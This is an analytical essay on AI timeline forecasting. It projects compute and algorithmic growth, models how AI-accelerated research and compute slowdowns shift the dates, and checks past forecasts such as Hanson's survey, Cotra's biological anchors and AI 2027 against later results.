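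Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no direct evidence on how much slow processes will limit automated research. They consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most important example. They calculate that if diminishing returns are as mild as recent estimates suggest and nothing else slows progress, AI will advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. At that speed, a three-month training run would take as long as two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

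Laboratories could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before they begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

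### When to use each unit

Calendar years are the better unit when inputs will grow about as fast as they did during the period the estimate is based on. Counting years and counting inputs then give about the same timeline, and counting years requires no assumptions about how much compute can substitute for a researcher.

When input growth has changed, a forecaster should count inputs rather than elapsed years, as long as researchers have more promising experiments than they can run. The forecaster should count whichever input is in short supply. If projects are waiting for computers, a larger staff is a poor measure of progress. If people are the scarce input, the forecaster should discount their growth. Taking the square root, for example, makes 100 times as many researchers count as only 10 times as many.

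Elapsed time is the better unit when extra inputs would mostly duplicate work or sit idle until results arrive. The forecaster can list the steps that must happen in sequence and add up the shortest time each could take. If human-level AI needs eight more generations of models, and each requires a three-month training run that cannot begin until the last one ends, the work will take at least two years. The forecaster should give this minimum alongside any estimate based on inputs and use the later of the two dates.

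Once AI does most of the research, a forecaster should separate the time spent thinking from the time spent waiting for training runs. Suppose a year of human research consists of nine months of thinking and three months of training. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in under three days, but the training would still take three months unless the AI also found a way to shorten it. From then on, the number of training runs would be a better measure of the remaining work than the number of years or researchers.

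## Projecting inputs forward to a date

Once a forecaster has chosen an input and a curve, the date comes from a single division. If human level requires *X* more orders of magnitude of the input, and the input gains *g* orders of magnitude a year, then

$$\text{years left} = \frac{X}{g}$$

An input that grows fivefold each year gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and one that doubles each year gains 0.3. Seven more orders of magnitude would therefore take 10 years at the first rate and 23 at the second.

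The formula assumes that *g* stays constant, but *g* may change. Bengio and colleagues think that before 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically because AI helps with AI research.

### How fast inputs are growing

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on it have been scarce since 2024. They cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity is growing more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year, or one doubling every seven months.

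The number of machines that print the chips is growing much more slowly still, at 20% a year according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. AI computing power can grow faster than the number of machines only while chip designs improve or AI takes a larger share of the machines' output.

This also limits the largest training runs, which have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. A run that used 10% of total AI computing capacity today and grew fivefold a year would need all of it in five and a half years.

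The next table applies these rates to three of the curves from the earlier worked example, which starts from Hanson's 5% and assumes fivefold growth in compute from 2012. By the end of 2026, the doubling curve has 0.4 orders of magnitude left, the curve with an exponent of 0.05 has 6.5, and the straight line has 47.

| Annual growth | What has grown at this rate | Years for 0.4 orders | Years for 6.5 orders | Years for 47 orders |
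|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | training compute, high estimate | 0.6 | 9 | 67 |
| 4-fold | training compute, low estimate | 0.7 | 11 | 78 |
| 3.3-fold | total AI computing capacity | 0.8 | 13 | 91 |
| 2.5-fold | computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 1.0 | 16 | 118 |
| 1.2-fold | chip-printing machines | 5 | 82 | 594 |

Across the first four rows, the choice of curve changes the wait by more than a factor of 100, while the growth rate changes it by less than a factor of two. A better estimate of chip production is therefore of little use to a forecaster who has not settled on a curve.

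Some forecasters project spending instead, and then need a price to convert dollars into compute. According to Wiblin, the cost of a given amount of compute fell about 30% a year over the past decade. If the price keeps falling at that rate and spending doubles in a year, compute grows 2.9-fold, but at a constant price it only doubles.

The price has recently become harder to predict. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50%, probably because demand for AI was growing even faster than the supply of chips. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that the price will keep falling 30% every year. Compute as a whole may not have become more expensive, though, because newer chips may still offer more calculation per dollar.

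### What could slow the growth

Money is one possible limit on input growth. In July 2026, Wiblin put the AI sector's capital spending for the year at about $600 billion, though other counts come closer to $1 trillion. He estimates that the new data centres must earn about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, because chips have a limited useful life. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for more than $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the spending still depends on investors who expect revenue to keep rising.

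Those expectations can change quickly. In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its expected 2026 spending from $190 billion to about $205 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Investors' fears about the plan cut the company's market value by half a trillion dollars in one day that autumn, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

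Cunningham and colleagues also list power, the growth of the wider economy and local opposition as possible constraints. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after residents objected. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about a seventh of Wiblin's figure for spending in 2026 alone. Opposition had therefore not yet slowed total growth much.

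When the growth rate changes, the forecaster has to calculate each period separately. Suppose compute must grow by another 6.5 orders of magnitude, and it grows by 0.7 a year for three years, then by half as much. The first three years supply 2.1 orders of magnitude and the other 4.4 take 12.6 years, for a total of nearly 16 years. If growth stayed at 0.7 a year, the total would be about nine years.

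A gradual slowdown can have a larger effect. If compute gains 0.7 orders of magnitude in the first year and the annual gain then shrinks by 10% a year, 6.5 orders take 25 years. If the gain shrinks by 11% a year, compute levels off after 6.4 orders and never reaches 6.5. Nobody can forecast growth precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, so a date that depends on decades of slowing growth is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed slowdown.

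### How slower compute would affect the time horizon

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker made the most careful version of this calculation, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin with two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. Meanwhile the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate, which they estimated from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. (They had to guess which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them.)

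Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. If training compute grows at a rate *g_C* and algorithmic efficiency at a rate *g_A*, the time horizon grows at a rate

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

   where *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

2. Algorithms improve in proportion to growth in experimental compute, as the ideas production function implies in the long run. If experiments and training take fixed shares of total compute, then *g_A* = (*λ*/*β*)*g_C*, and

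$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

3. Both *g_Y* and *g_C* have been constant. Since *λ* and *β* are constants too, *ε* must also have been constant, which means that the time horizon is a power law in effective compute.
4. If *ε* stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate. Halving one halves the other.

Their estimates put *ε* at about 0.45 and *λ*/*β* at about 0.95, so the multiple is close to 0.9. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the trend METR measured. If compute grows twofold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

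The second step matters most, but the two steady trends are not enough to establish it. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of how much compute researchers had, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only about a quarter. Whitfill et al. get a slowdown of one half by assuming that compute for experiments, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress.

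They also tried relaxing this assumption by including human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But this check covers only human staff, and labour could grow much faster if AI systems can do research.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The third step implies that, among models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope across model families. They tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes with few other differences.

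Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The line flattened a little for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had less data for its size than was ideal. With an adjustment for this, the single slope explained 95%.

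This is good evidence for a power law over about four orders of magnitude, although it comes from only two model families, and most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. It provides little evidence about the second step, because comparing models with identical algorithms can show how much training compute helps, but not whether fewer experiments would have slowed the discovery of better algorithms.

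### The delays

To turn the result into dates, the paper uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate. OpenAI's compute would then grow about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. As a result, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend implies.

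Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, a milestone that still needs two doublings when growth slows arrives 14 months late, and one that needs six arrives 42 months late. At any given date, the 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

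Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When the authors let *ε* fall as compute rises, as the flattening in their data weakly suggests, the delay for a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They consider their main results a lower limit on the delay if returns diminish and an upper limit if returns increase.

Wiblin reports that time horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024, and that by July 2026 the best systems often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure these systems well. Starting from 18 hours, the middle of Wiblin's range, time horizons need 3.2 more doublings to reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. That would take until August 2027 at the recent pace and until mid-2028 at the earlier one. If compute growth doesn't slow until 2028, the slowdown would cause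 little or no delay to this milestone.

The faster pace is also hard to explain with the model. With a multiple of 0.9, a four-month doubling time requires compute to grow about tenfold a year, roughly twice as fast as in the best available estimates. Spending on reinforcement learning may have risen faster than those estimates show. If not, something besides compute must have sped up progress, and AI's own contribution to research is an obvious candidate.

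### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps with research brings the date forward, but it does not necessarily cause progress to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for that to happen with no growth in researchers or compute. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one more point takes about 15% more effective compute. In their estimates, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. Each one-point improvement in a model must therefore make research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

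They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public score rose by 16 points, while Anthropic engineers came to report that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overrate such gains and because research needs computers as well as labour. But it seems to be rising, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

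The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has a model that includes this feedback. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is well short of human-level AI. The model's closest equivalent to human-level AI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

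The model projects effective compute from trends in compute, human labour and automation, so it needs an estimate of how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The original version inferred this from time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite one would be enough. One method uses the leading company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

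An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple form of the model tracks the excess over 1. If uplift is *u*₀ today and the excess doubles every *d* months, uplift reaches *u** after

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

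All three numbers are partly guesses. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, which would bias the result downward. A survey of heavy users at Anthropic gave a median uplift of 1.25, and seven months later, in April 2026, the company's staff reported an average of 4. Taken literally, the excess over 1 rose 12-fold in those seven months, doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because colleagues he respects think growth is slower.

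### Which estimate moves the date most

| Estimate changed | New value | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 |
| Present uplift (2) | 1.04, low end of the METR study | 44 |
| Present uplift (2) | 4, Anthropic's staff survey | 13 |
| Doubling time (5 months) | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time (5 months) | 10 months | 42 |
| Required uplift (20) | 32, the full model's median | 25 |

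The required uplift is inside a logarithm, so it affects the projected date least. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. The wait is proportional to the doubling time. But over the range of published evidence, present uplift matters most, since the estimates from the METR study and the Anthropic survey lead to dates about two and a half years apart.

The requirement mattered more in the earlier version, which relied on time horizons. The AI Futures Project compared Kokotajlo's settings with those of his colleague Eli Lifland. Changing the doubling time from four months to 4.5 moved the date from June to October 2028, and changing the required time horizon as well moved it to December 2029. The new method replaces the uncertain guess about the required time horizon with an uncertain measurement of how much AI helps a company's engineers today. This is an improvement because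 the company can make that measurement now, while the required time horizon stays a guess until AI reaches it.

### The forecasters' dates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. All of them assume that progress goes as fast as technology allows, without a deliberate slowdown.

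Kokotajlo became more confident in August because all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the settings for each method. The AI Futures Project concedes that these people may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift estimates.

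The forecasters also adjust the model's results by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 was overconfident, and lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland made his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. The August version added the time it takes to train a new AI model before better algorithms can be used. The earlier version had left out this serial step, and including it made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

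Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, much more than they had expected.

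In response, all of them moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had made the earliest forecast in the group, giving even odds of reaching that milestone before 2029. They published the new forecast quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

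The size of this revision is consistent with the simple model, whose output depends most on the estimate of AI's present contribution. One new measurement moved the dates more than August's improvements to the model did. If METR's next estimate is near the bottom of its range, the dates should move back.

### What Google DeepMind has reported

Evidence from another company is more mixed. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, describes the safety report that Google DeepMind published in October 2026 on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The company found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, based partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

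AI can do much of the coding without transforming research. It wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong. Wiblin says that as AI takes over coding at AI companies generally, coding becomes a smaller part of what their staff do, and automation of the messier parts of research could lag behind for years.

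DeepMind also tracks its models on an internal index built from 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute.

DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on 30 November. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he attributed faster development and the better performance of recent models to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. But according to Xataka, he also credited investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there had been no sudden change.

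Both statements may be accurate. The October report's data ended in September, before some of the models Kavukcuoglu praised were released, and a real effect can be too small to detect in a few months of scores. The report is better evidence than the interview because it includes measurements. The report's 30% is also the lowest figure METR would have found unsurprising for Anthropic, so the companies' results could differ less than their public statements suggest.

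### Combining a slowdown with a speed-up

Compute growth can slow while AI speeds up research. The last table uses the earlier case with 6.5 orders of magnitude left, which would take 9.3 years at the old pace. In the second row, compute growth halves after three years, and progress slows in proportion. The columns compare no help from AI, a constant 1.7-fold speed-up, and a speed-up that starts at 1.7-fold and whose excess over 1 doubles every year, so that it reaches 2.4-fold after one year.

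| Years until human level | No speed-up | Constant 1.7-fold | Excess doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fivefold a year | 9.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Compute growth halves after three years | 15.6 | 7.9 | 2.9 |

The slowdown in compute still adds more than two years if the speed-up is constant, but comes too late to matter if the speed-up grows. However, the last column requires AI to be speeding up progress about sixfold by the end, which is impossible if, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume, research is limited by compute and extra labour contributes nothing.

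## Checking past estimates against what happened

AI does not yet meet most definitions of human level, so we can't yet measure the error in a forecast date such as 2050 or 2392. But we can already check many of the claims each date depends on, about how far a subfield would have come by now, how fast inputs would grow and how quickly algorithms would improve.

### Where the surveyed subfields stand

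If progress is constant, each answer in Hanson's survey implies how far the subfield should have come by today and when it should reach human level. The table shows both for six of the answers that AI Impacts lists. The last column adjusts for faster growth in compute. It assumes that compute grew 1,000-fold in the twenty years before each answer and fivefold a year afterwards, and that every tenfold increase produces the same amount of progress.

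| Subfield | Person and year | Human level at a constant pace | Covered by end of 2026, constant pace | Covered by end of 2026, faster compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Cardie, 2013 | 2093 | 33% | 81% |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 2196 | 15% | 33% |
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 2392 | 8.5% | 21% |
| Early human vision | Meese, 2014 | 2394 | 8% | 19% |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar, 2014 | after 3994 | under 1.6% | under 4% |
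| Human-understandable explanation | Husfeldt, 2017 | after 5997 | under 0.8% | under 1.6% |

The last column is probably too high for the later answers. Compute was already growing faster during part of the period those people described, so each tenfold increase brought less progress than the calculation assumes.

The estimates for language are the most clearly wrong. On the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used to compare AI with a well-educated adult, GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing in 2025. That is almost 70 years before the date implied by Cardie's answer and about 170 years before the date implied by Kautz's. Cardie may still have judged past progress correctly. Correcting the forecast of compute growth raises her figure for 2026 from 33% to 81%, so that forecast alone could explain most of her error. The same correction raises Kautz's figure only to 33%, so explaining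 his error also requires a steeper curve, better algorithms or a higher estimate of what language software could do in 2016.

The evidence on analogical reasoning is less direct. In the same tests, GPT-4 scored zero on on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. That category includes working out a rule from examples, which resembles analogy but is broader. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) describes progress on SimpleBench, a common-sense test with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high school students get about 75%. OpenAI's o1 got about half that, although it could do graduate-level mathematics, and by March 2026 the first models scored roughly as well as people.

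Test scores don't measure the share of the distance to human level that has been covered, but these scores are very hard to reconcile with 8.5%, or even 21%. Faster growth in compute therefore can't by itself explain the gap between Mitchell's extrapolation and the scores. Either the later tenfold increases in compute contributed more than the earlier ones, or better algorithms added a great deal that raw compute leaves out.

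AI is weaker at vision. GPT-5 scored four out of ten on it, up from zero for GPT-4, and in late 2026 the leading models still misread pictures that people find easy. But these results aren't a fair test of Meese's answer. His subfield was early human vision, the first stages of processing in the eyes and brain, and a program can describe a photograph without processing it the way those stages do.

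Robotic grasping also remains well behind language. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says some people hoped AI could practise physical tasks in simulated physics with automatic checking, as it does in mathematics, but that this has brought only limited gains. But slow progress doesn't make the year 3994 more credible.

Husfeldt's answer depends on what he meant by explanation. If he meant explaining a subject to a reader, the extrapolation was wrong by almost four thousand years, because language models are good at this, and Hanson thinks they write essays very well. He may instead have meant a program explaining how it reached its own answer. A fluent account need not describe the calculation the program performed, and researchers are still far from being able to check such accounts reliably.

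The survey ranked subfields better than it predicted their timing. Cardie's 20% for language was the highest answer for any subfield not already at human level, and language then advanced very quickly. Grasping had one of the lowest answers and is still among the slowest subfields. Explanation fits the ranking only if the term is taken in its stricter sense.

### Succeeding at tasks and replacing people

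In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano told Mounk that translation seems like a solved problem, yet the amount of translation work has not fallen. Customers may be ordering more translation because prices fell, or they may still want a person to take responsibility for the result. Either way, software can match people at a subfield's central task long before it replaces them.

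Test scores also don't measure cost. Kirgis points out that some recent gains come from larger models, longer reasoning, and running a model several times and taking a vote on the answers, all of which cost more. A system that matches people this way may not meet a definition that requires it to be as cheap as a human worker, especially if it has to run all day.

A larger gap separates tidy tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable answer, from the messy work that makes up much of most jobs. Wiblin calls the nature of this gap one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. In the best attempts to measure it, researchers have put AI managers in charge of simulated vending machines and of a real café and shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Until such experiments produce a reliable measure, success on a subfield's tests can refute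 a forecast for that subfield but doesn't show how close human-level AI is.

### What Hanson expects now

In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, he gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

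That date is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts derived from his survey, but the two estimates are for different things. Hanson thought ems were a little more likely than language models to reach human level first, so his 2150 covers both ems and ordinary AI. His date for ordinary AI alone would presumably be later.

His first main reason was that impressive demonstrations of AI had appeared in every decade since 1950. One of them had persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley in the 1980s, in the mistaken belief that machines were close to human level. His second was that AI's share of income had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Far more income went to human workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI.

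The share is still low. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, and even that would be less than 0.2% of world output. But the share is now rising quickly, since Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. At that rate, the share would go from 0.1% to 10% in two years, so anyone who waited for it to become high would have very little warning.

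Hanson's newer post on Overcoming Bias gives no date and no longer argues from the fraction of the distance to human-level AI already covered. He wrote it after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He suspects that this was a one-time jump, or that the tests no longer measure what they were meant to. His main question is whether an AI that becomes extremely good at mathematics and programming could easily learn everything else. He bets that it couldn't, because he thinks cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning. If he is right, even runaway improvement in those two fields would take decades to spread through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

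He also sees little effect on most jobs. He notes that the total pay of programmers has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. That expectation holds only if customers buy so much more software that demand for programmers grows. One reader commented on the post that it was too early to see an effect on wages, because companies hadn't yet completed a yearly round of reviews and hiring since AI's benefits became obvious.

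The slow spread of technology is the best supported part of Hanson's case. But it mostly concerns how soon AI will change the economy, and AI could be able to do nearly all cognitive tasks for years before most employers used it that way. His bet about learning is more relevant to human-level AI. Language models are some evidence against it, because one kind of training produced useful abilities in translation, programming, conversation and much else. Hanson could reply that the training text covered all those subjects, and that the largest recent gains are in fields where a computer can check the answers.

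### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on inputs is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not it matches people at each task.

Her method divides a distance by a speed. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, projected how much compute a developer could afford each year, and looked for the year in which the second figure would overtake the first. Since nobody knew the requirement, she derived it from biology in several ways:

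- the calculation a brain performs during one human lifetime;
- the calculation all nervous systems performed during evolution;
- a model about as powerful as the human brain, trained with machine learning;
- a model with about as much information in it as the human genome.

The brain estimate also needed an assumption about how long the training tasks take. Learning from tasks that take a month uses far more compute than learning from tasks that take a second, because each attempt lasts longer. Cotra gave each possibility a weight and combined them into a range of compute requirements.

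According to Hadshar's analysis for the Forecasting Research Institute, the model gave about a 46% chance that enough compute would be available by 2050, and Cotra's own median was 2050. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress and that spending on them would soar. He thinks her forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that training would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated a yearly gain of 200%, which is a tripling. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

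If Cotra's total was 3.6-fold a year and algorithms contributed 1.3-fold, she expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. The next table shows how long it takes to close that gap at various constant growth rates.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
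|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's, with compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting algorithms alone moves the date nine years earlier, and correcting compute alone moves it four years earlier. Counted from 2020, all of these dates are earlier than Cotra's 2050 because she expected growth to slow over time. The comparison still supports Alexander's diagnosis. Her strange choice of anchors also mattered less than many critics supposed, because at 10.7-fold annual growth, a requirement that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only one year.

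Cotra knew that this part of her model was weak, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on training a general system that nobody had yet built. Her adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error on algorithms, and the choice of study accounts for the rest. Alexander argues that the study's rate was too low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find, while methods at the frontier were improving much faster.

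Another possible reason is that algorithmic progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve at their rate of about 2.1-fold a year, the wait is 14 years instead of 12, so Cotra's forecast was too slow on either estimate.

### Disputes about what went wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 (Alexander's figure for Cotra's model) to 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Alexander treats this as evidence that the approach works when its inputs are right, because 2030 fits current expectations.

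But current expectations are forecasts too, and they have moved in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was about fifty years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been a year earlier. Crox's result shows that measured growth rates and Cotra's requirement together imply a date around 2030. It can't show that the requirement is correct, which nobody will know until someone trains such a system.

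Alexander also gives the critics some credit. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, though he grants that reasoning models brought a noticeable jump in 2024. Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster before then. This second argument supported an earlier date whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly, and so far it has held up better than the first. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast depended heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper. He was too worried about hardware, but he noted in an aside that there was little evidence for the figure for algorithmic progress.

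Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's use of single values for quantities as uncertain as the rate of algorithmic progress. As the table shows, letting that rate range from 1.3-fold to threefold a year would have spread the answer over nine years, even without counting uncertainty about the anchors. Cotra's model instead gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as the current median.

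A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed a less technical explanation, that social pressure may have roughly determined which dates seemed reasonable. If so, a higher rate of algorithmic progress would have led Cotra to adjust something else until the date was acceptable again. The reader did not accuse her of doing this deliberately. Alexander replied that she had little room for such adjustments because hardly any other research on algorithms existed. The reader answered that she did have other choices, since her 2022 update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Claims about unconscious motives are hard to test, but the exchange is a good reason to settle on each input before calculating the date.

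Forecasters with no stake in Cotra's conclusion did no better. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a tournament that included questions about hardware prices, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Data from 2023 already contradicted some of the tournament's forecasts, even though they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. The question about algorithms also used the AlexNet comparison, so it had the same weakness as Cotra's main source.

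### Forecasts over one to three years

Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario, and judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. At that pace, something the scenario expected to take ten months would take 11 to 14. If the pace stayed at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

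The average hides errors in both directions. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. The scenario correctly predicted that automated coding would be the main development of early 2026, but China did not merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, as the scenario had forecast. It also predicted more public attention to AI than surveys have found.

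AI's contribution to research was further behind schedule than most of the other measures. Part of that shortfall came from misjudging the starting point rather than the growth curve, because the group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when it published the scenario. The group graded its own work and chose how to combine the measures, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general finding that events were somewhat slower than predicted. The predicted dates for the scenario's boldest claims, about what happens after AI takes over AI research, had not yet arrived.

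Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results and found that most forecasters were too cautious. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
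|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

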